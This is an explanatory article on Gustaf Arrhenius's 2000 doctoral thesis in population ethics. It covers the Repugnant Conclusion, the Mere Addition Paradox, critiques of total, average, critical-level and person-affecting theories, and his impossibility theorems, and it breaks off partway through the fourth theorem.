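# Gustaf Arrhenius's doctoral thesis Future Generations: A Challenge for Moral Theory (2000)

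## The question of the thesis and what it counts as evidence

*Future Generations: A Challenge for Moral Theory* (2000) is Gustaf Arrhenius's doctoral thesis in population ethics, the part of moral philosophy concerned with outcomes that differ in how many people live, who they are and how well their lives go. By 2000, philosophers had spent about thirty years looking for a theory that would rank such outcomes without conflicting with firm moral convictions. Arrhenius examines the theories they had proposed and argues that each conflicts with at least one such conviction. He then draws up short lists of weak requirements and proves that no possible theory can meet all the requirements on any one list. The challenge in the title is that if these requirements express considered moral beliefs, those beliefs contradict each other, and it is hard to see how anyone could justify a moral view that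 contains them.

Arrhenius signed the acknowledgements in Uppsala on 17 April 2000. Sven Danielsson supervised the thesis, Wlodek Rabinowicz was Arrhenius's advisor, and Kaj Børge Hansen checked all the theorems. Arrhenius had defended an earlier version of part of the work at the University of Toronto as *Population Axiology* (2000). He holds doctorates from both Toronto and Uppsala, according to *Gustaf Arrhenius*, his profile at the Institute for Futures Studies, which he now directs.

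### Three futures

The thesis first presents the problem as a story about three possible futures. In the A-future, the present generation has lived at the expense of later ones and the population has kept growing, so the world is crowded and everyone has a poor quality of life. The B-future has fewer people, though still many, all with very high welfare. The C-future results if people aim for B and half succeed. The counterparts of the B-people are as well off as planned, but population growth has not slowed, and a vast number of other people have lives that are poor but still worth living. A and C have populations of about the same size.

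Arrhenius gives no figures, but the following fit his description if zero marks a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

| Future | Lives | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion at level 12 | 120 billion | 12 |
| B | 1 billion at level 100 | 100 billion | 100 |
| C | 1 billion at level 100, 9 billion at level 1 | 109 billion | 10.9 |

Most people will say that B, a smaller world of excellent lives, is better than A, a crowded world of poor ones. C has the same number of very well-off people as B, plus nine billion others whose lives are worth living. It seems odd to call C worse merely because those others exist, so C is not worse than B. In A, the worst-off nine billion are at 12 instead of 1 as in C, a total gain of 99 billion, while the best-off billion are at 12 instead of 100, a total loss of 88 billion. A also has perfect equality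 and a higher total and average than C. Calling A worse than C seems to express a preference for inequality, so A is not worse than C.

But if A is not worse than C, and C is not worse than B, then A should not be worse than B. This contradicts the first judgement, that A is worse than B.

The story simplifies the Mere Addition Paradox, which Derek Parfit introduced in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit did not accept all three judgements. He denied that C is not worse than B, and perhaps also that A is not worse than C. Arrhenius calls his own version "hopelessly vague" and treats it as a starting point for analysis. He does not claim that anyone faces such a choice in practice, since showing that would take a good deal of economics, political science and environmental science, which he does not attempt. He is interested in the threat to the consistency of moral belief, which has to be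 stated in exact terms.

### Welfare, contributive value and the ranking of populations

Arrhenius uses "welfare" to mean how good or bad a whole life is for the person who lives it. He distinguishes this from the life's beauty or drama and from its moral merit, since a morally good person can have a miserable life. He takes no side on whether welfare consists of pleasure and the absence of pain (hedonism), the fulfilment of desires, or a list of goods such as knowledge, friendship and health. His general results hold on any of these views.

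They do need a dividing line between lives with positive welfare, which are worth living, and lives with negative welfare, which are worse than neutral for the person who lives them. Arrhenius tries out seven definitions of a neutral life. Under one of them, a life is neutral if living it is as good for the person as never having existed. The philosopher John Broome objects that never existing cannot be worse for anyone, because there would be nobody for it to be worse for. Arrhenius prefers a definition that avoids the comparison with non-existence. Under this definition, a life is neutral if it has the same welfare as a life with no good or bad components, which for a hedonist is a life without pleasure or pain.

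Arrhenius assumes little about how welfare can be measured. Some lives must be comparable across persons, so that "Rysiek is better off than Erik" makes sense, but other pairs of lives may be incomparable, and none of the requirements depends on adding up or averaging welfare. The figures in the table above therefore assume more than the thesis needs. He keeps his assumptions weak because some theorists had suspected that the paradoxes arise only when philosophers treat welfare as a quantity that they can sum over people, and that objection doesn't apply to a proof that never sums welfare.

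The *contributive value* of a life, as distinct from its welfare, is the difference the life makes to the value of the population it belongs to. If a population that includes a man called Scott is better than the same population without him, with everyone else unaffected, his life has positive contributive value. Some theorists, including classical utilitarians, hold that contributive value equals welfare. Others set a critical level, a positive level of welfare that a life must exceed before its existence makes a population better. For an average utilitarian, who ranks populations by average welfare, a life's contributive value depends on the welfare of everyone else. Adding a life at level 1 to the B-future lowers the average and so makes things worse, but adding the same life to a world of misery would improve it. The second judgement in the story, that C is not worse than B, is a claim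 about contributive value. Arrhenius refuses to settle such claims by definition. Defining a life worth living as one that makes a population better would imply that theorists who disagree are confused about words, when they are making a claim about value that may be right or wrong.

A *population* is a finite set of lives, each identified by who lives it and what kind of life it is. A *population axiology* ranks all possible populations by the relation "at least as good as". The relation must be transitive, so if it holds between X and Y, and also between Y and Z, then it holds between X and Z. It may leave some pairs of populations unranked.

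Allowing populations to be unranked means that the three judgements about the futures can be consistent. If two populations are unranked, neither is worse than the other, so "not worse than" does not pass along a chain. If B is better than A, and C cannot be ranked against either, all three judgements are true. They become inconsistent if the third judgement is strengthened to "A is *at least as good as* C". B, being better than A, would then also be better than C, which contradicts the second judgement. The exact version of the paradox later in the thesis has this form.

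All comparisons carry the clause "other things being equal", which means that the populations are about equally good in every respect other than welfare that bears on their value. If one world had many cultures and the other only one, the verdict might reflect the cultures, so the clause rules that difference out. Arrhenius takes the clause to require equal value, not identical facts, which matters when people's desert is considered. Suppose that everyone in two worlds is a terrible sinner who deserves torment. Although the people deserve the same in both, one might prefer the world where they fare badly, because what they get there is closer to what they deserve. On his reading, other things are equal only if the fit between what people deserve and what they get is equally good in both worlds. The clause does not hold fixed the size of the population, the length of the lives or the identity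 of the people, because the thesis studies how these affect value.

### The Repugnant Conclusion and the Quality Condition

The simplest population axiology is Total Utilitarianism, the part of classical utilitarianism that says how good outcomes are and leaves aside which actions are right. It adds up the welfare of everyone in a population X:

TU(X) = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

Here n is the number of lives in X, and each u is the welfare of one of them. The formula implies what Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion: for any large population with very high welfare, some much larger population of lives barely worth living would be better. In his original wording, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006) quotes, the first population has at least ten billion people.

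Ten billion people at level 100 have a total of 1,000 billion. A population of 1,001 billion people at level 1 has a total of 1,001 billion, so it is better. If the first population is raised to level 1,000, the second only has to be ten times larger. In general, n people at a high level u are worse than m people at a low level v whenever m exceeds nu/v. Arrhenius points out that this assumes a larger population at the low level is always possible. To the best of his knowledge, nobody had formally noticed this assumption. He thinks it is safe, since there is no largest finite number.

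A life barely worth living may be long and drab, but it may also contain ecstasies that only just outweigh its agonies, or be pleasant and very short. In one stark example, Arrhenius describes a huge population made up mostly of somewhat happy children who live for only a few years.

Most writers find the Repugnant Conclusion unacceptable, though a few accept it; Michael Huemer, in *In Defence of Repugnance*, holds that the intuition against it is among the best candidates for revision. Those who reject the conclusion would naturally require a theory to avoid it, but Arrhenius does not use that requirement, for two reasons. First, the figure of ten billion is arbitrary and refers only to people alive at one time, whereas the same worry can arise about the whole of history or a single family. Second, a theory could technically avoid the conclusion by leaving some large population of excellent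 lives *unranked* against every larger population of lives barely worth living. No such larger population would then be better, but the theory would not imply that excellent lives in any number are at least as good.

His replacement is the Quality Condition, which requires that at least one perfectly equal population with very high welfare be at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare. The condition doesn't specify a population size, and a theory can't satisfy it by leaving these populations unranked, because a population is not "at least as good" as one it is unranked against. The condition is otherwise very weak, since a theory can satisfy it while ranking all but one population of excellent lives below some population of barely tolerable ones.

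A second requirement, the Egalitarian Dominance Condition, is even less controversial. If two populations are the same size, and one is perfectly equal and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, then it is the better population. For example, ten people at level 5 are better than ten people at various levels below 5. The condition doesn't address how to weigh one person's loss against another's gain, or how many people there should be, and it would be hard to find a plausible theory designed to deny it. Some theories still violate it unintentionally.

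The thesis replaces avoidance of the Repugnant Conclusion with the Quality Condition. Neither implies the other by itself. But if a theory ranks every pair of populations and respects Egalitarian Dominance, then avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion means it also satisfies the Quality Condition, so its defenders cannot treat that condition as an extra demand.

### Intuitions and weak conditions

Requirements like these are *adequacy conditions*, which any acceptable theory should meet. Their support comes from intuitions, meaning considered beliefs that survive reflection. Arrhenius grants that intuitions may be prejudices of the culture one grew up in and that we will have to give some of them up. Others, such as the belief that one should not inflict pain unnecessarily, are widely shared and hold up under scrutiny. Conflict with a belief of that sort is a reason to reject a theory. He considers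 agreement with such beliefs and internal consistency necessary, though probably not sufficient, for a moral theory to be justified.

A common complaint about this method is that it is too weak, because beliefs firm enough to survive criticism are close to truisms and would rule out only the wildest theories. The three futures suggest the opposite worry, that a few such beliefs might together rule out every theory.

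Nearly all the test cases in the thesis are imaginary, and some philosophers object that intuitions about unreal cases prove nothing. Arrhenius replies by distinguishing the ways a case can be impossible. Some populations are beyond present technology, but technology changes, and excluding such cases would rule out thinking about the future at all. Others might conflict with the laws of nature. Arrhenius argues that this alone does not disqualify them, since people could easily judge the act of torturing innocent people with a physically impossible device. He thinks a case should be excluded when people cannot clearly grasp what it involves. He therefore excludes infinite populations, whether or not nature permits them, because great mathematicians have made mistakes about infinity and moral intuitions are unlikely to do better. He also avoids realistic examples for the sake of clarity, because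 a real policy choice raises many moral considerations at once, while a simple case isolates one or two.

Arrhenius admits that the test is vague, but he thinks very large finite populations pass it because anyone who can imagine n people can imagine n + 1. This is a fair reason to think such cases are intelligible but a weaker reason to trust people's reactions to a trillion lives, so a defender of Total Utilitarianism has some grounds to object here.

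Weakness in a condition is a merit. One condition is logically weaker than another if the second implies it but not the other way round. Any theory that violates the weaker condition therefore violates the stronger one too, so a proof from weak conditions covers at least as many theories and has fewer premises that anyone could comfortably reject. This is why the Quality Condition requires only a single population, though most people who hold the underlying belief would require many more. But passing such a weak test proves little, since a theory could satisfy the Quality Condition and still be absurd.

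Arrhenius assumes only that welfare counts when everything else is equal, which he takes to be a minimal demand on any moral theory. Fairness, liberty and virtue may also count in the ranking of populations. Philosophers who believe in rights or desert therefore cannot dismiss the results as a problem only for utilitarians, because their own theories also need an account of how to compare two populations that differ only in the number and welfare of their members.

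## Evidence from cases: why each existing theory is rejected

Arrhenius examines the population axiologies that philosophers and economists had proposed by 2000. In each family, he looks for a pair of populations that the theory ranks in a way hardly anyone could accept. He begins with Total Utilitarianism, which implies the Repugnant Conclusion, because most of the other theories are attempts to avoid that conclusion.

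### Total Utilitarianism

Torbjörn Tännsjö, Richard Hare and Jesper Ryberg deny that the Repugnant Conclusion is as repugnant as it sounds. Their defence depends on where the neutral level lies. Hare suggests that even people who live in luxury may be only just above the point at which they would stop preferring to exist. Tännsjö thinks that people with enough to live on usually have lives worth living but rarely get much beyond that, even if they own many gadgets. If so, the vast population in the Repugnant Conclusion lives roughly as prosperous people do today, and such a world does not sound terrible.

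Arrhenius replies that the objection to Total Utilitarianism compares two populations and does not depend on how well off we are. Suppose that everyone now alive is barely above neutral welfare. In one future, the population grows enormously and everyone stays at that level. In another, it stays the same size and everyone rises to very high welfare. The second future still seems clearly better. If we discovered that our own lives are poor, we would learn that the present world is worse than we thought, but nothing about how poor lives compare with excellent ones.

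Tännsjö may be making the bolder claim that no possible life has very high welfare, which would make the Repugnant Conclusion vacuously true. Arrhenius finds this incredible, and he can restate the problem without mentioning very high welfare. Tännsjö is a hedonist who adds up the happy and unhappy moments of a life, so for him a life of one minute of slight happiness has positive welfare. Total Utilitarianism then implies that for any population living as people in rich countries now do, some population of one-minute lives would be better. This version avoids the dispute about the neutral level, but it won't persuade anyone who is prepared to accept that implication. A defender could also say that the example involves more lives than anyone's intuition can handle.

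### Average welfare and variable value

Average Utilitarianism, the most popular theory among welfare economists according to Arrhenius, divides total welfare by the number of lives:

AU(X) = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n

Under this theory, ten billion people at welfare level 100 rank above any number at level 1, which avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. But one person at level 101 ranks above the ten billion. Arrhenius calls this the Reversed Repugnant Conclusion: for any population with very high welfare, a population of one person with slightly higher welfare would be better.

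Arrhenius finds a more damaging result when people are added to a population. If the population is one person at welfare level 11, adding nine people at level 1 lowers the average to 2, while adding one person at −3 lowers it only to 4. Average Utilitarianism therefore ranks adding one life that is worse than neutral above adding nine lives worth living, although the original person is at 11 either way. This is an instance of what Arrhenius calls the Sadistic Conclusion, that it can be better to add people with negative welfare than to add people with positive welfare.

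The average view also gives too little weight to suffering. If everyone's welfare is −100, adding people at −90 raises the average and so counts as an improvement. Parfit had rejected the view on this ground, using a case in which sadistic tyrants truthfully promise that any new children will suffer slightly less than everyone else.

Average Utilitarianism even implies a relative of the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 people already live at −100. Adding ten people at 100 gives an average of about −33, while adding 3,000 people at 1 gives about 0.3, so Average Utilitarianism ranks the second addition higher. Arrhenius develops the idea behind this case into the Weak Quality Addition Condition, which requires that for any population X, there is some perfectly equal group with very high welfare that is at least as good an addition to X as any group with very low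 positive welfare. Average Utilitarianism satisfies this condition because the high-welfare group can be different for each X, and a large enough group at 100 would raise the average higher than any number of people at 1 could. It violates only a stronger version, which requires the same high-welfare group to work for every X, whereas Total Utilitarianism violates both.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed a compromise between the total and the average. His theory X′ multiplies average welfare, Q, by a function of population size that grows more and more slowly:

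Value of X = f(n) × Q, where f(n) = 1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹ and k lies between 0 and 1

If k is 0.9, f(n) rises from 1 towards a ceiling of 10. In a small population, an extra person raises f(n) substantially, so the theory behaves like Total Utilitarianism. In a very large population, an extra person hardly changes f(n) and only the average matters, which is how Ng avoids the Repugnant Conclusion.

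Arrhenius tests the theory on a population of one person at level 100, with k = 0.9. Adding two people at +1 gives an average of 34, which is multiplied by f(3) = 2.71 for a value of about 92. Adding one person at −1 gives an average of 49.5, which is multiplied by f(2) = 1.9 for a value of about 94. The theory therefore ranks adding the person at −1 above adding the two people at +1, so it too implies the Sadistic Conclusion.

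Either addition lowers the value from its starting point of 100. Ng's theory therefore violates the Mere Addition Principle, according to which adding people with positive welfare does not make a population worse. Ng admits this but replies that, with k close to 1, the theory can respect the principle in the more compelling cases, where the newcomers are not much worse off and the population is not yet very large. Arrhenius objects that at k = 0.99, adding a billion people to an existing billion makes things worse even if the newcomers have 75 percent of the others' welfare. Still, he leaves the Mere Addition Principle off his list of adequacy conditions because several authors reject it, Parfit doubts it when the extra people are much worse off than the rest, and together with a weak egalitarian requirement it leads to the Repugnant Conclusion.

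Arrhenius requires the Non-Sadism Condition, under which adding any number of people with positive welfare is at least as good as adding any number with negative welfare. Erik Carlson was not convinced. In *Mere Addition and Two Trilemmas of Population Ethics* (1998), he considers two ways of enlarging a large population of people with excellent lives. One adds an enormous number of people whose lives are barely worth living, who then make up the vast majority. The other adds a single person whose welfare is just below neutral, which leaves almost everyone with an excellent life and nobody very unhappy. Carlson thinks one could reasonably call the first result worse.

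Arrhenius suspects that this argument is persuasive because people tend to think of lives barely worth living as bad for the people living them. But he concedes that there may be reasons to resist the condition in particular cases, so he uses the Weak Non-Sadism Condition instead. It requires only that there be some negative welfare level, and some number of lives at that level, such that adding any number of people with positive welfare is at least as good as adding those lives. The level can be as low, and the number as large, as one likes.

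Carlson's example does not apply to the weaker condition, but the average view still fails it. If a population has a million people at level 100, adding a thousand people at −100 lowers the average to 99.8, while adding a million at level 90 lowers it to 95. On the average view, adding the thousand miserable lives is therefore better. For any number of tormented lives, a large enough starting population gives the same result. Ng's theory also fails the condition, because it behaves like the average view when populations are large.

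Theodore Sider's variant weights people by rank, with the happiest counting most, and so avoids the Sadistic Conclusion. But if each weight is half the one before, it ranks two people at 15 and 2 above two people at 10. Sider did not endorse the variant because of this anti-egalitarian result.

### Critical levels

The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson add up welfare as Total Utilitarianism does, but first subtract a positive critical level, c, from each life:

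CLU(X) = (u₁ − c) + (u₂ − c) + … + (uₙ − c)

Suppose c is 10. A life at level 1 then contributes −9, so a population of such lives gets worse as it grows and can never become better than an excellent one. But a life at level 9 contributes −1, even though it is worth living. A hundred people in agony at −90 contribute −10,000 in total, while 10,001 people at level 9 contribute −10,001, so the second population is worse.

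The general result, which Arrhenius calls the Very Sadistic Conclusion, is that for any population of lives with negative welfare, however large and however badly off, some population of lives with positive welfare is worse. Critical-Level Utilitarianism therefore fails even the Weak Non-Sadism Condition. The theory can also rank a population below a smaller one in which everyone is worse off. With the critical level c still at 10, a hundred people at level 8 contribute −200, while ten people at level 5 contribute −50.

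Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005) defend critical levels partly by arguing, in *Population Ethics and the Value of Life*, that people who do not exist have no interests, so it makes no sense to say that someone gains by coming into existence. They therefore accept that adding a life worth living may not improve the world. This explains why a life at level 9 might add nothing, but not why ten thousand such lives should be worse than a hundred lives of agony.

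Another defence replaces the single critical level with a range. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1996), in *Quasi-orderings and population ethics*, had already described rankings that leave some populations of different sizes unranked. The thesis examines a version whose range runs from zero up to some positive level. If two populations differ in size, one is better only if it comes out better at every level in the range. Populations of the same size are compared by total welfare. With a range from 0 to 10, the population of 10,001 people at level 9 scores far higher than the hundred people in agony when c is 0, but slightly lower when c is 10. The two populations are therefore unranked, so the Very Sadistic Conclusion no longer follows. Using a range also blocks the Repugnant Conclusion.

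Arrhenius answers that the range view leaves the wrong populations unranked. Most people think ten thousand lives worth living are plainly better than a hundred lives of agony. The Quality Condition and the Non-Sadism Condition both require one population to be *at least as good* as the other, so the range view violates them.

Arrhenius accepts that some pairs of populations may well be unranked, for example if liberty and welfare both matter and nothing settles how to weigh them. But the populations here differ only in size and welfare, so anyone who leaves them unranked needs a reason that comes from welfare itself. One such reason would be that different people's welfare can't be compared, but Blackorby and his co-authors rely on such comparisons. Some pairs of lives may be impossible to compare, but a life of agony can be compared with a life worth living. Economists have continued to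 work on ranges of this kind. *The structure of critical sets*, by Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, studies how two families of these ranges are related.

The better reply is *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics* (2001), in which Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson treat avoiding the sadistic conclusion, in a form close to Arrhenius's very sadistic conclusion, as a desirable axiom. They report that no principle can satisfy it along with their other axioms, and they still defend positive critical levels. One of the other axioms is independence, the requirement that the welfare of people who are equally well off in two outcomes should make no difference to how we compare those outcomes.

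They illustrate it with a parent who can either help a disabled child or have a second child. Helping leaves the parent at 6 and the child at 5. Having the second child leaves the three of them at 6, 0 and 6. On the average view, which option is better depends on how well Euclid's life went. If his life was at level 4, helping the child gives the higher average, 5 against 4. If it was at −10, having the second child does, 1/2 against 1/3. Critical-level theories avoid this absurdity because Euclid's life adds the same amount to the value of both options. The Very Sadistic Conclusion then looks less like a plain refutation of these theories and more like something we must accept to keep independence, though it is very hard to accept.

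### Person-affecting views

All the theories so far treat two populations as equally good if they match life for life in welfare, whoever the people are. Some philosophers think that this is the mistake, and that value must be value *for* someone. Arrhenius states their idea as the Person Affecting Restriction, under which one outcome is better than another only if it is better for at least one individual. He adds that an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody.

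The implications depend on whether existing can be better for a person than never existing. David Heyd seems at times to hold that the two are incomparable, so that a comparison of two outcomes ignores anyone who exists in only one of them. Arrhenius shows that this leads to a contradiction with three outcomes and three groups of people. The welfare levels below are illustrative.

| Outcome | x-people | y-people | z-people |
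|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | never exist |
| B | never exist | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | never exist | 2 |

Only the y-people exist in both A and B, and they are better off in B, so B is better than A. By the same reasoning C is better than B, and A is better than C. But if C is better than B and B is better than A, then C must be better than A.

Giving up the transitivity of "better than" does not save Heyd's view, because the view goes wrong even in the Energy Policy Case, which has only two outcomes. A country can adopt an energy policy that makes its present people slightly better off, but waste from the new system will later make the lives of future people miserable. If the country rejects the policy, different people will live in the future, and their lives will be very good. No future person exists in both outcomes, so on Heyd's view only the slight gain to present people counts, and adopting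 the policy is better. Giving special weight to misery does not help, since Arrhenius can change the example so that the victims' lives are just barely worth living.

This feature of the case is realistic, because who comes into existence depends on who conceives a child and when, and a major policy changes both in many small ways. Arrhenius asks anyone who doubts this whether they would have been born if the First World War had never happened.

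The alternative is to say that existing with positive welfare *is* better for a person than never existing. Arrhenius thinks one can say this without implying that never existing is worse for anybody. But then the person-affecting restriction doesn't rule out total utilitarianism, because every happy life benefits the person who lives it. A total utilitarian can restate the theory as a sum of benefits to people, and it still implies the Repugnant Conclusion.

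Other theorists restrict whose welfare counts. Presentists count only people who exist now, and Jan Narveson sometimes writes as if he holds this view. Actualists count everyone who has existed, exists or will exist. Necessitarians count only those who will exist whatever we choose, and Peter Singer appears to propose this in *Practical Ethics*. None of these views follows from the Person Affecting Restriction, under which a gain to a future person matters if that person exists in both outcomes.

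In their strict forms, presentism, actualism and necessitarianism all violate the Egalitarian Dominance Condition. Suppose two populations are the same size, but everyone in one has the same excellent life and everyone in the other is in torment. A presentist must rank the two as equally good if all these people would live in the future, an actualist if none of them will ever exist, and a necessitarian if the existence of each depends on the choice.

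A presentist could reply that we should rank only complete outcomes, which include the people alive today. If everyone is better off in one complete outcome, present people are too, so the violation disappears. But suppose an action would affect only people who live 300 years from now, and would make them much better off. Arrhenius thinks it obvious that we should judge the action by comparing their lives, but strict presentism gives those lives no weight.

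Actualism also has the odd implication that whatever a country does can be wrong, at least if the right action is the one with the best outcome. This happens in a variant of the Energy Policy Case in which there will be no future people if the country rejects the policy. If the country adopts the policy, the miserable people are actual, their suffering counts, and the country ought not to have adopted it. If the country rejects the policy, those people never exist, only the small loss to present people counts, and the country ought to have adopted it.

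Weaker versions count everyone's welfare but give favoured people more weight. For example, the economist Partha Dasgupta suggests counting the living standards of existing people twice. This avoids the starkest results. But when a choice makes no difference to existing people, Dasgupta's theory ranks the possible future populations by their total welfare, which again leads to the Repugnant Conclusion.

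### The Asymmetry

Many people think we have reason not to create someone who would be miserable, but no reason to create someone merely because they would be happy. Philosophers call this the Asymmetry. In terms of value, it means that adding a life with negative welfare makes a population worse, while adding a life with positive welfare makes it neither better nor worse. The claim about happy lives is part of a wider intuition that adding people is in itself neutral. In *The Welfare Economics of Population*, Broome (1996) tries to fit this intuition into a coherent theory of value.

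Arrhenius doubts the first part of the Asymmetry. He suspects that people who find it attractive are thinking of cases where extra children would burden existing people or use up resources that could relieve suffering. His main objection is again that it conflicts with Egalitarian Dominance. Suppose we can add either a group of people with very low positive welfare or an equally large group who all have the same very high welfare. Arrhenius says the Asymmetry implies that the two additions are equally good or incomparable, although the second is obviously better.

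This argument assumes that "neither better nor worse" means "equally good", so that both enlarged populations are as good as the original and therefore as good as each other. It fails if the enlarged populations are instead unranked against the original, because one of them can then still be better than the other. A theory with a range of critical levels that starts at zero and has no upper limit allows this. Under this theory, adding a happy life never makes things better or worse, adding a miserable one always makes them worse, and total welfare still ranks populations of equal size. The theory fails the Quality Condition, so it does not solve the larger problem, but it shows that the Asymmetry and Egalitarian Dominance are compatible.

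Arrhenius keeps what he takes to be the main intuition behind the Asymmetry, that relieving suffering matters more than making happy people happier. If negative welfare weighs more than positive welfare, we generally have stronger reason to avoid creating miserable people than to create happy ones, but we still have some reason to create happy ones.

### The remaining theories and the limit of testing by cases

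Arrhenius also rejects Christoph Fehige's view that only frustrated preferences count, because it ranks an empty world above one full of excellent lives with a single frustrated preference each. He rejects James Griffin's suggestion that enough excellent lives are better than any number of lives barely worth living, because he thinks it gives too little weight to the worst-off. He also rejects Fred Feldman's adjustment of welfare for desert, because it still implies the Repugnant Conclusion when populations are equally good with respect to desert. He is more sympathetic to the priority view, which gives extra weight to gains for the worse-off, but it mainly concerns distribution among a fixed number of people and does not settle how many people there should be.

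Testing by cases refutes theories one at a time. If Ng chose a different function f, or Blackorby and his co-authors chose different critical levels, a critic would have to check the new theory from the beginning. Sometimes one argument covers a whole class of theories. *Revisiting variable-value population principles* proves that, given a fairly mild assumption about limits, a broad class of theories like Ng's cannot avoid the Repugnant Conclusion without implying the Sadistic Conclusion. However many proposals fail, though, someone might still find a theory outside that class that passes every test in the thesis.

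## Evidence from proof: the six impossibility theorems

Arrhenius turns from cases to proofs to cover theories that nobody has proposed yet. He supposes that some population axiology, whatever its formula, meets every condition on a list, and he derives a contradiction. This shows only that at least one of the conditions is false. The proof does not identify which one, so its force depends on how hard the conditions are to reject.

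Chapter 10 of the thesis contains four theorems about which populations are better, ordered so that their conditions become harder to reject. Chapter 11 adds two about which acts are wrong.

### What the proofs assume

The four theorems about value assume that "at least as good as" is transitive, that there is a possible population of every finite size at every level of welfare, and that some lives can be compared across persons. The last assumption links them to Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem in social choice theory, which already applies when the set of people is fixed. Without comparisons of welfare between people, there is no reasonable way to rank even populations of the same size. The standard remedy is to allow such comparisons. Arrhenius allows them from the start and asks whether they are enough once the number of people can vary, so this remedy does not avoid his theorems.

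He also assumes Discreteness, which says that only finitely many welfare levels lie between any two levels. One level is then "slightly lower" than another if it is the next one down. He doubts that we could distinguish lives so finely that there would always be another level in between. But even if there were, one could select lives whose levels are separate and as close together as one likes. A theory that ranks all populations has to rank those made up of the selected lives, so a contradiction among these populations is enough for the proofs. Later critics have attacked Discreteness.

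The exact conditions replace the vague terms "very low positive welfare" and "very high welfare" with bands of welfare levels. The low band starts at the lowest positive level and contains at least three levels, and the high band lies somewhere above it. The proofs work wherever a theorist chooses to set the upper limit of the low band and both limits of the high one.

### Trading quality for quantity

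The first theorem combines the Quality Condition and Egalitarian Dominance with the Quantity Condition, which requires that for any number of people at a positive welfare level, some larger number at a slightly lower positive level be at least as good.

The argument can start with ten people at welfare level 100. Some larger population at level 99 is at least as good, some larger population at level 98 is at least as good as that, and so on down to a vast population at level 1. By Egalitarian Dominance, the same number of people at level 3 would be better than the population at level 1. By transitivity, the population at level 3 is also better than the original ten people. The chain can begin with any population of excellent lives, so every such population is worse than some population with very low positive welfare. This contradicts the Quality Condition.

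Arrhenius does not think the theorem is a convincing argument against every theory. People who reject the Repugnant Conclusion will probably also reject the Quantity Condition, for the same reasons. But the theorem shows that if they keep the other two conditions and transitivity, they must hold that at some point as welfare falls, no increase in numbers can make up for a further tiny drop.

### The Mere Addition Paradox made exact

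The second theorem is a version of the Mere Addition Paradox with weaker premises. Earlier versions used the Mere Addition Principle, which several philosophers reject. Arrhenius replaces it with the Dominance Addition Condition, under which adding people with positive welfare while making everyone else better off does not make a population worse.

Unlike earlier versions, the Inequality Aversion Condition does not compare totals or averages. It requires that, for any three levels of welfare and any number of people at the highest, there is some larger number of people at the lowest level such that having everyone at the middle level would be at least as good. James Griffin holds that enough excellent lives are better than any number of drab ones. He can avoid the earlier versions by denying that the two kinds of life belong on a scale that allows adding or averaging, but this does not avoid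 the Inequality Aversion Condition, which requires only that lives can be ranked as better or worse off.

To follow the proof with illustrative figures, suppose that ten lives at level 100 are a population that the Quality Condition requires, one at least as good as any number of lives at levels 1 to 3.

| Population | Compared with the row above | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 10 lives at 100 | | |
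| 10 lives at 101 and 1,000 at 1 | not worse | Dominance Addition |
| 1,010 lives at 2 | at least as good | Inequality Aversion |
| 1,010 lives at 3 | better | Egalitarian Dominance |

The 1,010 lives at 3 are better than the 1,010 lives at 2, and therefore better than the mixed population of 10 lives at 101 and 1,000 at 1. By the Quality Condition, the ten lives at 100 are at least as good as the 1,010 lives at 3, so they are also better than the mixed population. But this contradicts Dominance Addition, which implies that the mixed population is not worse than the ten lives at 100.

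The thesis states Dominance Addition using "not worse". If it used "at least as good" instead, every row would be at least as good as the one above it, and the 1,010 lives at 3 would be better than the ten lives at 100. Thomas (2016), in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, points out that the thesis's weaker wording gives a slightly weaker result. The ten lives at 100 are then not at least as good as the 1,010 at 3, which is enough to violate the Quality Condition, but the two populations might be unranked.

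The figure of 1,000 is an example. Inequality Aversion requires only that *some* number of people gaining be large enough, and the proof can use that number. Levelling takes 99 from each of ten people, or 990 in total, and gives 1 to each of a thousand people, so a thousand is enough for anyone who adds up welfare. Someone who cares more about large individual losses might require a million.

Both new conditions have opponents. A critical-level theorist will reject Dominance Addition. If the critical level is 10, for example, adding the thousand lives at level 1 lowers the population's value by far more than the gains to the other ten people raise it. The levelling step is also open to doubt, because ten people lose almost everything that made their lives excellent while each of the others gains very little. In Arrhenius's example, the gain is one less mildly painful pinprick on a person's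 fifth birthday. One could reasonably deny that preventing any number of pinpricks outweighs such losses.

Arrhenius replies that a gain can be significant and still leave someone with very low lifetime welfare. Suppose a disease will kill a child before the age of ten, and a medicine would delay its progress by a couple of years. The child's life would still be very short, but the extra years matter, and he finds it hard to deny that enough such gains could make up for the losses of far fewer people. This reply helps only if the welfare levels in the proof are far enough apart. In the fourth theorem, he instead derives levelling from a condition about much smaller losses.

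### The strongest list of conditions

The third theorem uses Egalitarian Dominance, Inequality Aversion, the Weak Quality Addition Condition and the Non-Sadism Condition, under which adding happy people is at least as good as adding miserable ones. It does not use the Quantity Condition or Dominance Addition, and none of its conditions requires that adding happy people never make a population worse.

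The remaining condition, Non-Extreme Priority, limits how much a single bad life can count. It requires that there be some number n such that n lives with very high welfare and one with slightly negative welfare are at least as good as n + 1 lives with very low positive welfare, regardless of who else exists. A theory that counts only suffering violates this condition because it ranks one slightly bad life as worse than the loss of any number of excellent ones.

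Since Carlson and others had doubts about Non-Sadism, the fourth theorem needs only the Weak Non-Sadism Condition. In exchange, Arrhenius replaces two other conditions with logically stronger ones that he finds at least as convincing:

- **Non-Elitism** replaces Inequality Aversion. If one of the best-off people drops by a single step, there is some number of worse-off people such that raising all of them to the same new level makes up for it.
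- **General Non-Extreme Priority** replaces Non-Extreme Priority. If any one person, at any level, drops by a single step, there is some number of other people such that raising them from very low to very high welfare makes up for it.

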